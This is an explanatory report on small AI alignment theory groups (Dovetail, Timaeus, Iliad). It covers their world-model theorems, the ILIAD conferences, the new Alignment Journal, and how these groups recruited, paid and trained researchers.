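The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the current state and doesn't act randomly. Its goals can be sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or choices between such sequences. A goal's depth is its number of steps. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate.

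Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by offering the agent bets. For example, a robot might have a faulty button that turns on a light 70% of the time. The robot must press it ten times and can choose between two goals. If its first move is A, the light must come on at most k times; if its first move is B, the light must come on more than k times. When k is 6, B is better, with a 65% chance of success. When k is 7, A is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect robot switches from B to A at seven out of ten, so an observer can infer the 70% from its choices without looking inside it.

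For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate models. But these models can still be inaccurate about rare events, because when P is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is nearly five times P. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues goals only for the next step needs no world model.

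They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell with depth at about the predicted rate. This suggests the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, at least in small worlds.

The theorem's main limitation for Dovetail's question is that it concerns what an agent does, not how it is built. A huge lookup table that chose correctly for every goal would pass the same test and yield the same probabilities. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the agent's choices encode the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A system can therefore "contain a world model" in their sense without having agent structure in Altair's sense.

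### Random agents, hidden states and simpler goals

Santiago Cifuentes joined Dovetail as a fellow in November 2025 and three months later published the group's most substantial result so far. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the DeepMind theorem in three ways.

The original theorem left open whether an agent could avoid learning about its world by acting partly at random. Cifuentes shows that it can't, provided its failure rate is below one half. The bets still work, but the observer now looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to choose A than B. The limit of one half is necessary for this method, because an agent that always tossed a fair coin between A and B would have at least half the best possible chance of success while revealing nothing. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. At depth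 201, with P = 0.5 and a 10% failure rate, the maximum error rises from about 0.053 to 0.079.

Cifuentes then drops the assumption that the agent can see which state it is in. The theorem holds even if all states look the same. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make as many attempts as it needs. The only decision that matters is therefore its first, between A and B, and it has to know the odds to choose well.

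Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that it depends on the goals referring to the true states of the world, so the agent could achieve one without ever finding out. If the goals referred to observations instead, and every state looked the same to the agent, it could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. Most real tasks have time limits, so this extension probably applies less to practical agents than its title suggests.

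In the third extension, perhaps the most useful, Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, such as making the light come on once or keeping it off several times in a row. Dovetail's 2025 advertisement for fellows had listed a more plausible set of goals as an open project, because the original bets combine a vast number of possible sequences. If an optimal agent prefers the single success to four failures in a row, but prefers three failures in a row to the single success, then P > (1 − P)⁴ and P < (1 − P)³, so P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

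For agents that don't act randomly, the error now shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, much faster than the original 1/√n. The goals are simpler but still rather artificial, since few useful tasks require an agent to repeat one action until it produces the same result fifty times in a row.

The paper has had some attention outside alignment research. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), on using language models as world models for agents, cites it.

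### What robust policies must have in common

Winter Cross, another fellow in the same cohort, wrote *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, which models a system as a finite automaton. This is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states, and its final state determines the system's action.

A lookup table can come arbitrarily close to perfect performance in any one finite environment, so Cross looks at what happens as the environment grows. Eventually, situations appear that are not in the table, and the machine takes a default action. In the long run, its performance can grow no faster than that of a machine that always takes the default action. Therefore, a system can't be a lookup table if its performance grows faster than that of every machine that always takes the same action.

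Cross then proves that the automaton of such a system must contain at least two distinct loops, because it must assign infinitely many inputs to each of at least two actions, and a machine with finitely many states can only do that by revisiting states. The loops let it group inputs by a shared pattern instead of storing each one separately.

This is an inference from behaviour to internal structure, which the DeepMind theorem doesn't provide. The structure is very modest, though, since the program that checks for an odd number of 1s also has two such loops. Cross says the result is a long way from agency and suggests extending it to more powerful machines, or adding assumptions about the environment that would require a world model or a search process.

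Cross also worked on the fragility of value, the idea that an AI optimizing for almost the right values could still produce a terrible outcome. In that work, Cross found that if simpler possibilities get more probability, the probability of a fixed event can be arbitrarily large or small.

### An agenda on a wiki

Altair defined Dovetail by its agenda partly because he had too many problems to work on alone. He also wrote in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that he wanted a say in which problems received the group's resources but didn't think he should be its public face. A shared name and agenda let him direct the research without making himself the focus.

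Altair published the agenda as a wiki because he had found it very hard to write one standard explanation. Applicants and grantmakers need detail on different parts, and agent foundations draws on many fields but has no agreed definitions of its own. Linked pages let readers choose how much background they want. In *About this wiki*, he explains that he wrote all of it himself but used "we" because he meant the ideas to become part of the group's background culture. He was not very happy with the result and thought it should be about twice as long.

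Altair let the first four fellows choose the projects that interested them most, and they chose four different ones. He later thought some would have been just as happy on a shared project, which would have made collaboration easier. Four of their eight posts explained existing mathematics, and two contained small original results. Altair valued the explanations because most research is poorly explained and writing them shows people the limits of their own understanding.

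The talks that ended each fellowship give some idea of how the work changed once ARIA was paying for it:

| First fellowship, early 2025 | ARIA-funded fellowship, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| What a world model is (Alex Altair) | World models in random agents and partly hidden worlds (Santiago Cifuentes) |
| The agent structure problem and the internal model principle (José Pedro Faustino) | Structure in robust policies (Winter Cross) |
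| Whether agent-like behaviour generalizes (Alfred Harwood) | World models (Margot Stakenborg) |
| Building blocks of ontologies, the concepts an agent uses to describe the world (Daniel C) | Computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store and use information (Léo Cymbalista) |
| What selection for performance implies about structure (Dalcy Ku) | The reward hypothesis, that maximizing a reward can express any goal (Guillermo Martin) |

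Both groups of fellows did purely mathematical work on the same central question, but from different starting points. The first group spent much of its effort on the older control theorems and their weaknesses. The DeepMind paper appeared in June 2025, between the two fellowships, and gave the second group a theorem worth extending. In its call for fellows, Dovetail (2026) described world models as a running theme of its research. Its full agenda is broader and also covers planning and values, but none of these theorems shows that an agent must have either.

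### Whether the theorems apply to trained networks

The main doubt about this research is that it may have little relevance to the AI systems people build. The theorems assume worlds with a fixed list of states and unchanging probabilities, or very simple machines. A language model deals with people and software that change in response to it, and nobody can list all the states of that world.

The lookup-table argument also applies to language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about six billion billion possible sequences of only four tokens, so no network could store a separate response to every prompt. A large network must therefore use patterns. But it could rely on many separate rules of thumb, like the one about the left wall, and no theorem yet shows how well a network must perform to rule this out.

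Dovetail doesn't work on machine learning itself, but it says its theorems "should apply to ML systems." Dovetail's *Our research agenda* calls this a bet that a few general properties, such as how strongly a system optimizes and how close it is to an ideal agent, largely determine whether the system is safe. The group also expects mathematics to be a more efficient way to understand these properties than studying existing models, and it expects the results to be usable in practice.

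The bet is reasonable in one respect, because Altair's hoped-for theorem would use a model's size, running time and performance, which developers can measure without understanding the network's internals. Its conclusion could also help interpretability researchers, since Dovetail's *Defining agents* suggests that a formal test for agents would probably have to locate their world models and values.

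The best evidence for the bet so far is DeepMind's experiment, in which the method worked on trained agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, though in a world with just 20 states. Someone could try the same method on a language model in a larger simulated world with known probabilities, but Dovetail's agenda is purely mathematical, so it leaves such tests to other researchers.

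## The ILIAD conferences and the organization that grew from them

The ILIAD conferences have brought theorists from several schools of thought to Berkeley every August since 2024. Timaeus, Orthogonal and Dovetail work so differently that their members could otherwise easily ignore one another. One of the organizers, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, now also runs Iliad, an organization that teaches courses, supports research fellows and hopes to start new groups.

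### A summit that led to Timaeus

The forerunner was the singular learning theory (SLT) summit of June 2023. It began with a week of online tutorials streamed from the Topos Institute, according to Lin's *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (2023). In the second week, participants met at an inn in Berkeley for talks and discussions, with a weekend hackathon for building SLT tools. The summit aimed to teach SLT to alignment researchers and start new collaborations, according to its announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity* (2023).

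The second aim succeeded quickly, since Timaeus's agenda came out of the summit. A follow-up conference took place in Oxford in November, and *Apply now for the DevInterp 2023 Fall Summit* (2023) soon carried a note that the conference was full. The summit is the clearest case of a meeting that led to one of the new organizations. But three of the four founders were on its list of speakers before it began, so they might well have worked together without it.

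### How the conferences work

On 5 June 2024, *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) invited applications to the conference. The agent foundations team left MIRI that month, and one of its members, Scott Garrabrant, was a confirmed speaker. About 120 people attended the conference, which ran from 28 August to 3 September at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley.

ILIAD is an "unconference", which means that participants propose and lead many of the sessions themselves. For those who found that daunting, the organizers also arranged workshop tracks. Jesse Hoogland led the one on SLT and the philosopher Daniel Herrmann the one on agent foundations. Two other tracks covered research traditions from outside the small alignment organizations:

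- Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield pioneered, studies how little a system needs to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Paul Riechers of Simplex led this track.
- Causal incentives research uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an agent would gain from observing or influencing. Tom Everitt led this one.

John Wentworth ran a fifth track on how it all fits together.

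Tickets were free, and people could ask for help with travel or accommodation. This matters for researchers living on small grants, who have no employer to pay for a flight to California. But the organizers received many more applications than they had places, and in 2025 ILIAD warned that it might not be able to help everyone who asked.

The second conference, ODYSSEY, took place on 25–29 August 2025 and again had more than 100 participants. Longterm Wiki's copy of the conference website lists people from Timaeus, Simplex, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the interpretability company Goodfire. The topics now included scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't check directly. ILIAD planned for 150 to 200 people at the third conference, AENEID, on 3–7 August 2026. The format stayed the same, and tickets were still free.

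### What participants trace to the meetings

Abram Demski's *Research Reflections* (2025) gives a useful account of what ILIAD did for research. He wrote that for a decade he had watched research partnerships in AI safety drift apart, because people in a young field have to follow their own taste and their tastes eventually differ. In 2025 he felt this reverse, as his own ideas, Garrabrant's and those of their colleague Sam Eisenstat began to fit together.

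Demski wrote a paper for ODYSSEY on updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows whatever policy would have looked best before it made any observations. He asked when such an agent would want to rewrite itself to decide differently. It would if somebody offered a prize to everyone who didn't use UDT, but that problem seems unfair because it rewards an agent for how it decides rather than for what it does. Demski therefore defined fair problems first, then proved that in some of them, a UDT agent that expects to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. He also gave conditions under which that expectation comes true. This work is close to the question of trust between intelligences that he had been working on when he left MIRI.

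Eisenstat's ODYSSEY paper, *Condensation*, is about the nature of concepts. Demski considers it a leap forward for Wentworth's work on the same subject, though Eisenstat disagrees with Wentworth about some of the philosophy. Demski had long found Wentworth's work interesting in the abstract, but after reading *Condensation* he wanted to use it, and he planned to rewrite his own paper in Eisenstat's formalism.

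It is less clear how much of this ILIAD caused. Demski dates the change to a conversation with Garrabrant at a different conference, at Carnegie Mellon University that spring. Garrabrant and Eisenstat were already in his usual circle, so ILIAD didn't introduce him to them. It did give Demski and Eisenstat an occasion to write their ideas down, which matters a lot in a field where good ideas can stay in private conversations for years. Demski said Eisenstat's thinking on concepts had been murky to him until the paper appeared.

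An organizer replied that they had started ILIAD because they suspected research directions had more in common than people assumed. Demski's experience supports this within agent foundations, and another commenter reported a similar feeling. Demski's account is weaker evidence that the conferences have connected agent foundations with SLT or computational mechanics, because nearly everyone in it works on agents or abstraction.

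### Nine papers in eight months

The organizers also wanted a place to publish. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, described a divide between universities and the Alignment Forum. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and reinvent old results, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow and avoid the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel saw substantial truth in many of these complaints.

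On its first attempt, ILIAD took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference, a delay the organizers called silly. They had randomly assigned two reviews to everyone who submitted a paper, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. But their main uncertainty had been whether they would get enough submissions, and they did. They also thought the overall quality was good.

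For ODYSSEY they offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also offered one reviewer of each accepted paper another $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a public summary for people deciding whether to read the paper. The expected cost was about $850 per paper. The first reports came in promptly, but the reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies.

The Alignment Journal later published three of these abstracts as examples, and they include points that the authors' own abstracts leave out. In the abstract for Demski's paper, Herrmann warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic, because the contribution is mainly conceptual. Another abstract, for a paper on how general abilities might appear suddenly as AI models grow, includes the comment that the paper doesn't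 explain why the jump happens. The editors picked these three to advertise the idea, so they may well be better than average.

### The Alignment Journal

The proceedings grew into a permanent journal. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, set out to publish theoretical work that needs a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but that machine learning conferences would probably reject. The planned process works like this:

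1. The editors screen a submission and announce it publicly, and any researcher can volunteer to review it.
2. A senior editor usually recruits an "action editor" to lead the review.
3. The reviewers, who are anonymous at this stage, discuss the paper privately with the authors.
4. If the editors accept the paper, one reviewer writes the reviewer abstract. Authors who can't accept its wording may withdraw the paper.
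5. The journal publishes the paper with both abstracts and, by default, the reviewers' names.

Reviewers would earn much more than they did at ODYSSEY. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 per page. The editor would double this for an excellent review, then add $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for the reviewer abstract. A reviewer who submits an excellent review of a 20-page paper two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. The editors consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable because a typical research paper in the US costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They acknowledge that payment could look odd to other academics or lead to disputes over quality. Some good reviewers, including most staff of UK AISI, couldn't accept the money.

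The Alignment Journal requires papers to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. It will reject interpretability papers that only report what somebody found in a model. The journal also asks for negative results, such as counterexamples to published guarantees and formalizations that failed for a clear reason. That should suit Dovetail, whose members have spent a lot of time finding out what older theorems fail to prove. The senior editors include Daniel Murfet of Timaeus and Vanessa Kosoy of CORAL, so some of the editors lead groups whose work the journal was created to publish.

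Speculative philosophy is a harder case for the journal. One commenter argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take work that was unclear even to its author. The reply was sympathetic but cautious, because appearing to lack rigor, even slightly, could hurt a new technical journal. This is probably the right choice for winning over mathematicians, but it means that the earliest and vaguest work, from which several of these agendas started, will stay on the forums.

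The schedule has slipped. The editors had hoped to start taking submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, but in late summer they were still inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. They have promised to publish data on turnaround times and author satisfaction, which would let outsiders judge whether paying reviewers works. They eventually aim to publish papers about a month after submission.

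Even the journal may be too slow for some researchers. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who advises it, co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026. The institute will bypass peer review when necessary and publish through lecture notes and blogs, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026).

### From a conference to an umbrella organization

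Iliad, the organization, dates from May 2025. By August 2026 Iliad had 15 to 20 full-time staff, roughly twice as many as Timaeus had in early 2025. Like the journal, it is a project of Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS. It has set up three programmes for newcomers:

| Programme | Length | Support | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Residency, with PIBBSS (January 2026) | 6 weeks | $6,000–15,000 stipend | Write a research proposal for funders |
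| Intensive (from April 2026) | 3–4 weeks | $5,000 allowance | Taught introduction to technical alignment |
| Fellowship (from June 2026) | 11–14 weeks | $6,000 a month in the September cohort | Research with a mentor |

The residency was the most direct attempt to produce new organizations. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* was mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would spend six weeks in London with a mentor, writing a proposal based on one of 35 suggested directions or one of their own. Iliad would then help them apply to funders such as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and UK AISI, in the hope of securing 6 to 24 months of funding for a new research group or another project.

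The residency turned the path that Timaeus's founders had taken into a programme open to people its organizers didn't know. It is hard to tell whether it worked. Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* (2026) calls the residency a pilot and presents the two new programmes as its successors, but it doesn't name any groups that residents founded or grants that they won. One visible result is that Dan MacKinlay, a PIBBSS research resident in London, became a managing editor of the Alignment Journal, which is a job inside the same network rather than an independent group with its own funding.

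### A month of theory

The Intensive is a full-time course with more mathematics and less coding than ARENA, an established course in alignment engineering. In its first version, Iliad taught 20 modules in 20 days. Students spent a day on SLT, another on agent foundations, and others on world models, data attribution and debate, so within a month they were introduced to most of the research traditions represented at the conference. They worked from ten until six on lectures, papers, discussions, and exercises in mathematics and code. About 15 researchers wrote the material, each on their own specialty.

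Iliad's director of education openly acknowledged that this was improvised. The writers finished almost every module of the first course no more than two days before it was taught. Iliad worked out what it wanted the summer Fellowship's fellows to produce only partway through the program. The director called Iliad "a chaotic place" where job descriptions and reporting lines change constantly.

Demand grew anyway, with applications per course rising tenfold between April and September. The April and June courses had about 16 and 15 students, and the August one, held in Berkeley straight after AENEID, had about 37. Participants in the first course called it "life changing" and "one-of-a-kind", but Iliad collected and selected these testimonials. The director attributed the praise and interest mainly to the course's novelty and to Iliad's outreach. There is no independent evidence yet of what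 the graduates have gone on to do, though the course only began in April 2026.

Iliad is expanding quickly because its leaders think there is little time. In addition to the Fellowship that began in September, it opened cohorts starting in October, November and December 2026, explaining that "timelines are short". Gietelink Oldenziel wrote in 2026 that superintelligence might arrive by Christmas of that year if the race between developers continued. The December fellows finish in March 2027. If he is right about the date, most of the fellows will have been too late to matter, so the expansion makes sense mainly if superintelligence arrives later. MIRI had given up on theory over a similar worry about time. Iliad's other response is to automate research, and by mid-2026 it was recruiting engineers for that.

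### More groups like Timaeus and Simplex

Iliad also wants to incubate new research "bets" similar to Timaeus and Simplex. According to Gietelink Oldenziel, who co-founded Timaeus, both organizations treat alignment as fundamental science and build on a sophisticated mathematical framework from an older scientist, Sumio Watanabe for Timaeus and Crutchfield for Simplex. This suggests that a new bet could start by putting a small team on a mature mathematical theory that nobody has applied to alignment.

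By mid-2026 Iliad said it was already incubating research organizations, and it advertised for someone to manage its relationships with them and write grant applications. The advertisement doesn't name the organizations, so the only evidence that they exist is Iliad's own statement. Timaeus and Simplex aren't evidence that incubation works, since both were running before Iliad was founded. They also had founders who had chosen their own theory and were committed to it. An incubator can supply money, administration and introductions, but it is less clear that it can supply that kind of commitment.

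### Who gets in

Iliad has mainly helped people with strong mathematics enter the field. In its announcement of the autumn programmes, it said it would select applicants by "estimated mathematical strength". For the Intensive, this usually means a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, though Iliad also considers research experience and motivation. Under these criteria, Orthogonal's founder, Tamsin Leake, would probably have struggled to get a place.

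The older routes, though, favoured people who already belonged to the community, because funders of independent theorists relied heavily on references and forum posts. A physicist who has never posted on LessWrong can now apply to Iliad in about ten minutes for a funded month of training. Iliad has also put the course materials online, including exercises with solutions, according to David Udell's announcement.

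Formal credentials matter less than the advertisements suggest. One applicant to the Intensive had taken undergraduate courses in calculus and probability and was self-taught in linear algebra and real analysis. Iliad replied that this would probably have been enough for the April course. For the more selective Fellowship, Iliad wants the kind of person who would have a doctorate in a mathematical subject or be working on one, but it doesn't require the degree.

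The April course, however, was unusually easy to enter, accepting 16 of 40 applicants. A tenfold rise would mean about 400 applicants for September. If that course was as big as the one in August, it accepted fewer than one in ten, and the self-taught applicant's chances were probably much worse. Iliad intended to raise both its standards and its numbers.

Location is another barrier, since the courses take place in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Iliad can write invitation letters for foreign students but doesn't sponsor visas. The allowance is for travel and housing, so students also have to go without pay for the month. In August 2026, Iliad was looking for someone to develop an online version, which could reach far more people at a much lower cost per student.

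## Whom the organizations hired and how they trained them

Independent researchers largely selected themselves, by picking a question and looking for a funder who would trust them with it. Timaeus and Dovetail already had research questions and needed people to work on them, so they had to decide which skills to require, how much to pay and how much training to provide.

### Timaeus's first assistants

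The founders of Timaeus advertised for research assistants before announcing the organization. *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* (2023) offered work until at least March 2024 at $17.50 an hour, or about $35,000 a year. The founders had $70,000 to hire one to four people. They mainly wanted engineers, and preferred a skilled experimentalist who knew nothing about singular learning theory to a weaker programmer who knew some. An engineer with no research question of their own would probably have struggled to get a personal grant for alignment theory.

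Seventy people applied, and the founders interviewed ten. Even if they had filled all four posts, they would have taken fewer than 6% of the applicants, while the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was accepting about 19% of its applications around that time. The comparison is rough, because many people apply for jobs with little thought, and some of these applicants hadn't answered the questions. The founders also turned away some decent candidates who wanted to work part-time. Their main advice to everyone else was to make past projects easier to inspect. More than half of the applicants could have improved their applications just by tidying their GitHub profile or making a personal website.

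Several readers objected to the pay. One calculated that it was 76% below the minimum for a machine learning engineer at Google. Jesse Hoogland replied that academia was the better comparison, since $35,000 was normal there for assistants and doctoral students, who also received training. He added that the founders were paying themselves even less. A doctoral student answered that a PhD at least leads to a qualification employers everywhere recognize, which the founders couldn't offer.

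The pay looked better outside the United States, where the founders expected to find most of their hires. A reader in Thailand thought the budget was good for hiring in Asia. Still, Tamsin Leake's stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund had been $30,000 for six months, so someone who joined an organization could earn much less than a successful grant applicant.

### Better pay and written criteria

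Timaeus's later advertisements show how quickly this changed:

| Advertisement | Posts | Pay | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Research assistants | $17.50 an hour | Contract for about six months |
| July 2024 | Research assistants | From $35 an hour | Six-month contract, no benefits |
| February 2025 | Research lead, scientists, engineer | $70,000–140,000 a year | Full-time, with benefits |
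| Mid-2025 | Director of operations | $135,000–162,000 a year | Full-time |
| April 2026 | Scientists, engineer | $80,000–200,000 a year | Employment or contract |

In July 2024 Timaeus was offering twice the original hourly rate, but its contracts were about as short as a typical LTFF stipend. A full year at $35 an hour comes to roughly $70,000, which was also the bottom of the salary range in February 2025. So for the lowest-paid new researchers, the main improvement in 2025 was security. They got five weeks' holiday, healthcare or its cash equivalent, and a job with no fixed end date.

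Maximum pay rose less after that than the table suggests. Timaeus' *Research scientist and research engineer roles*, from January 2026, lists salaries of $80,000 to $160,000. The $200,000 maximum in April is exactly $160,000 plus the 25% bonus it included for working in Berkeley, Melbourne or London.

Timaeus had grown from its four founders to eight people by early 2025, according to the organization, and had about 20 by April 2026.

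Selection also became more formal. In 2024, Timaeus gave candidates a half-hour coding interview and expected them to use language models during it. In February 2025, it paid candidates to do one or two four-hour tasks that resembled the job, then interviewed them and checked references. It also published separate requirements for each role. A research lead needed a PhD or equivalent experience and a record of leading projects, while an engineer could have a bachelor's degree and a strong background in software. A paid test lets people unknown in the field show what they can do, though Timaeus also told candidates that good references could notably strengthen an application.

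By 2026 Timaeus was looking for experimentalists to apply its measurements to larger models, theorists to extend the mathematics, and computational statisticians to improve the sampling methods on which the measurements depend. Someone working alone on singular learning theory would have to do all three jobs or find unpaid collaborators.

### The shortage of senior researchers

In February 2024 Timaeus consisted of three core team members, two research assistants and one research lead. It reported that its bottleneck was a shortage of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. Assistants were cheap to hire and easy to find, but they needed someone to assign their work and check the results.

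Daniel Murfet had been Timaeus's research director since its launch while still working as a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. According to MATS's page *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. Open Philanthropy had recommended its two large grants to Timaeus that January, which probably made the move less risky. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute still listed him under Melbourne in November 2025, so he may have kept a formal link with the university.

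Timaeus kept looking for senior people. It advertised for another research lead in February 2025, and in April 2026 it was launching a fellowship for tenured faculty and other senior researchers who wanted to contribute without leaving their jobs. The fellowship seems realistic, because few established academics are likely to give up a university career for a small nonprofit, as Murfet did.

By then AI research assistants were running experiments, writing code and doing theoretical calculations, which was changing the kind of help Timaeus needed. The main difficulty was directing the assistants and finding their mistakes. Timaeus compared this to supervising graduate students and favoured applicants who had supervised them. Beginners often learn a field by doing the routine work that AI had taken over, so a newcomer like those of 2023 would probably have been less useful in 2026. Resolution,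 which absorbed Timaeus later that year, chose not to recruit beginners.

### Who ran the organization

Founding an organization required researchers to do work they had little training for. Murfet had supervised students and run an academic group, but in a comment on Timaeus's launch announcement he wrote that "scientific institution building is a next-level problem" and asked to meet people who had done it.

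Stan van Wingerden at first handled operations and finances, although he had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had been chief technology officer of a trading firm. In mid-2025 Timaeus looked for a specialist to run operations. Timaeus' *Director of Operations* set out a paid practical test much like the one for researchers, and the minimum salary was almost as high as the maximum Timaeus was then advertising for scientists. That autumn Timaeus described van Wingerden as director of engineering, so paying for an administrator probably allowed him to return to technical work. Hoogland continued to do both, and MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* describes him as leading several research projects while working on outreach and operations.

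Dovetail was too small to employ this kind of specialist, so Alex Altair paid for small jobs instead. By February 2025 he had spent $3,840 of his LTFF grant on a website, graphic design, copy-editing and an online event. He also tried to hire contractors to write two theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but concluded that it would cost far too much. Dovetail's *Jobs* page advertises for an illustrator to work 5–10 hours a week, turning the researchers' hand-drawn sketches into diagrams.

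### Dovetail's first fellows

Altair looked for his first fellows in September 2024. In *Work with me on agent foundations*, he offered $25 an hour for 20 hours a week over three months, and almost everything was negotiable. A fellow might be an intern, Altair's mentor, or something in between, depending on who applied. Altair rated his own mathematics at about the level of a second-year graduate student and said the fellow might well know more.

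Candidates first had a short conversation, then an hour-long interview in which they and Altair came up with possible projects. Altair then paid them $200 to spend 4–8 hours writing a proposal, which they discussed in a final interview. The proposal tested whether candidates could turn an interest into a workable plan, which every independent researcher has to do and which applicants for personal grants do unpaid.

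Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and a fourth fellow continued from his AI Safety Camp project. The acceptance rate was about 21%, close to LTFF's, but Altair selected people on different grounds. According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he rejected some applicants because their mathematics was too weak and others because they were too advanced for him to help. He also rejected people whose interests were too far from his own, or who seemed to be applying for anything connected with AI. A grantmaker might have funded some of the people he considered too advanced.

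The four fellows were mostly early in their careers. Dovetail's *Contributors* lists undergraduates at the University of São Paulo and Harvard, a master's student at Imperial College London, and Alfred Harwood, who had a doctorate in physics.

By mid-February 2025 Altair had paid the fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work. They spent most of the three months learning the background, as his AI Safety Camp team had done. He extended the fellowship by four months because he thought results were much more likely once people had learned it. The fellows also organized sessions to read papers and textbooks together, which Altair found incredibly helpful.

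With four separate projects under way, Altair didn't have time to keep up with the technical details of all of them, even those he had suggested, and this made him less useful as a mentor. The weekly group meetings were mostly brief check-ins, so the fellows didn't follow one another's work closely either. He wished he had asked them to give talks after a few weeks. He still thought he was reasonably suited to leading, and began to wonder whether he should do only that and give up his own research. This may have been sensible, since he had not yet produced a result of his own, but he would have had to understand the fellows' work better to lead it well.

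### Fellows on British money

By the autumn of 2025 Harwood was leading the group with Altair, and ARIA's grant paid for a larger round with longer contracts. Dovetail kept the same four steps and paid £200 for the proposal. The salary was £36,000 a year, or about £17 an hour, which is close to the $25 an hour that the first fellows earned.

Dovetail called the first ten weeks an extended work trial. It expected newcomers to need about six weeks to learn enough to see how the ideas related to its research problems, and it didn't expect results by the end of the trial. Whether fellows could stay for the full year depended on how well their skills and interests fitted the agenda and how well they fitted into the group.

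At least seven people gave talks as the fellowship was ending in early 2026, according to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*. Their projects overlapped somewhat more than the first group's, and two of them modelled agents as machines with a finite number of internal states. Santiago Cifuentes's paper on world models came out at a stage when Altair's first fellows had barely finished catching up. But this is only one case, and Cifuentes had an unusually well-defined starting point, a theorem that Dovetail's advertisement had suggested adapting. The citation in *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists Cifuentes as the sole author, so Cifuentes got the same individual credit as an independent researcher would have.

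Dovetail's choice of applicants narrowed with ARIA's funding. In 2025 it was especially looking for people in the UK, and in the next round it required applicants to live there and have the right to work, according to *Research Fellowship (2026)*. But it was open to a wider range of backgrounds. Its advertisement on the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) site sought people with strong mathematical research ability, whether or not they had experience in AI safety.

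### People with their own agendas

Both organizations set out to hire people who would work within their research agendas. Dovetail would consider other projects only if they fit its research programme. Timaeus wanted its research lead to design new directions that fit its broader agenda. It also gave all employees time to explore new literature and tools, which is useful but offers much less freedom than a personal grant.

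This kind of hiring most benefited people with useful skills and no research agenda of their own. Someone with an original theory still had to find a grant, start a group or perhaps use one of Iliad's programmes to prepare a proposal. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who handled strategy and outreach when Timaeus launched, can now support several research traditions at once through Iliad.

Timaeus announced its first two research assistants in October 2023. One of them, George Wang, later wrote *Patterning* with Murfet. The same announcement listed Zach Furman as an independent researcher, and by February 2024 he was a Timaeus research assistant. The Future of Life Institute's page on him lists him at the University of Melbourne. Edmund Lau worked with Timaeus as a doctoral student and had moved to UK AISI by late 2025.

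These are people whose names kept appearing on papers and staff lists, so they probably make the training look more successful than it was on average. Some might have done as well elsewhere, since Lau, for instance, already had a university supervisor.

Harwood is the clearest example of someone moving from a personal grant into a theory organization. He had a six-month LTFF grant, then joined Dovetail's first fellowship, and interviewed applicants in the 2025 round.

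## How their work was reported and checked

An independent researcher answered mainly to whoever would decide on the next grant and to the readers of LessWrong. Founding an organization could add referees, if the group sent papers to conferences, and a fiscal sponsor or a board. Each of them could check only part of the work:

| Who checked | Examples | What they could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | LTFF, SFF, Manifund's regrantors, Open Philanthropy, ARIA | The plan, the people and whether to pay again |
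| Scientific peers | Referees at machine learning conferences | Whether a single paper was sound, new and clear |
| Online readers | Commenters on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Anything the group posted, including its strategy |
| A fiscal sponsor or board | Ashgro, for Timaeus and Orthogonal | Whether the group was spending its money properly |

A sponsor can refuse an improper payment, but it has no reason to check a proof, and it usually deals with its projects in private. Alex Altair had no sponsor in early 2025. LTFF had paid him personally, so he answered to the fund for the research and to the US tax authorities for the income.

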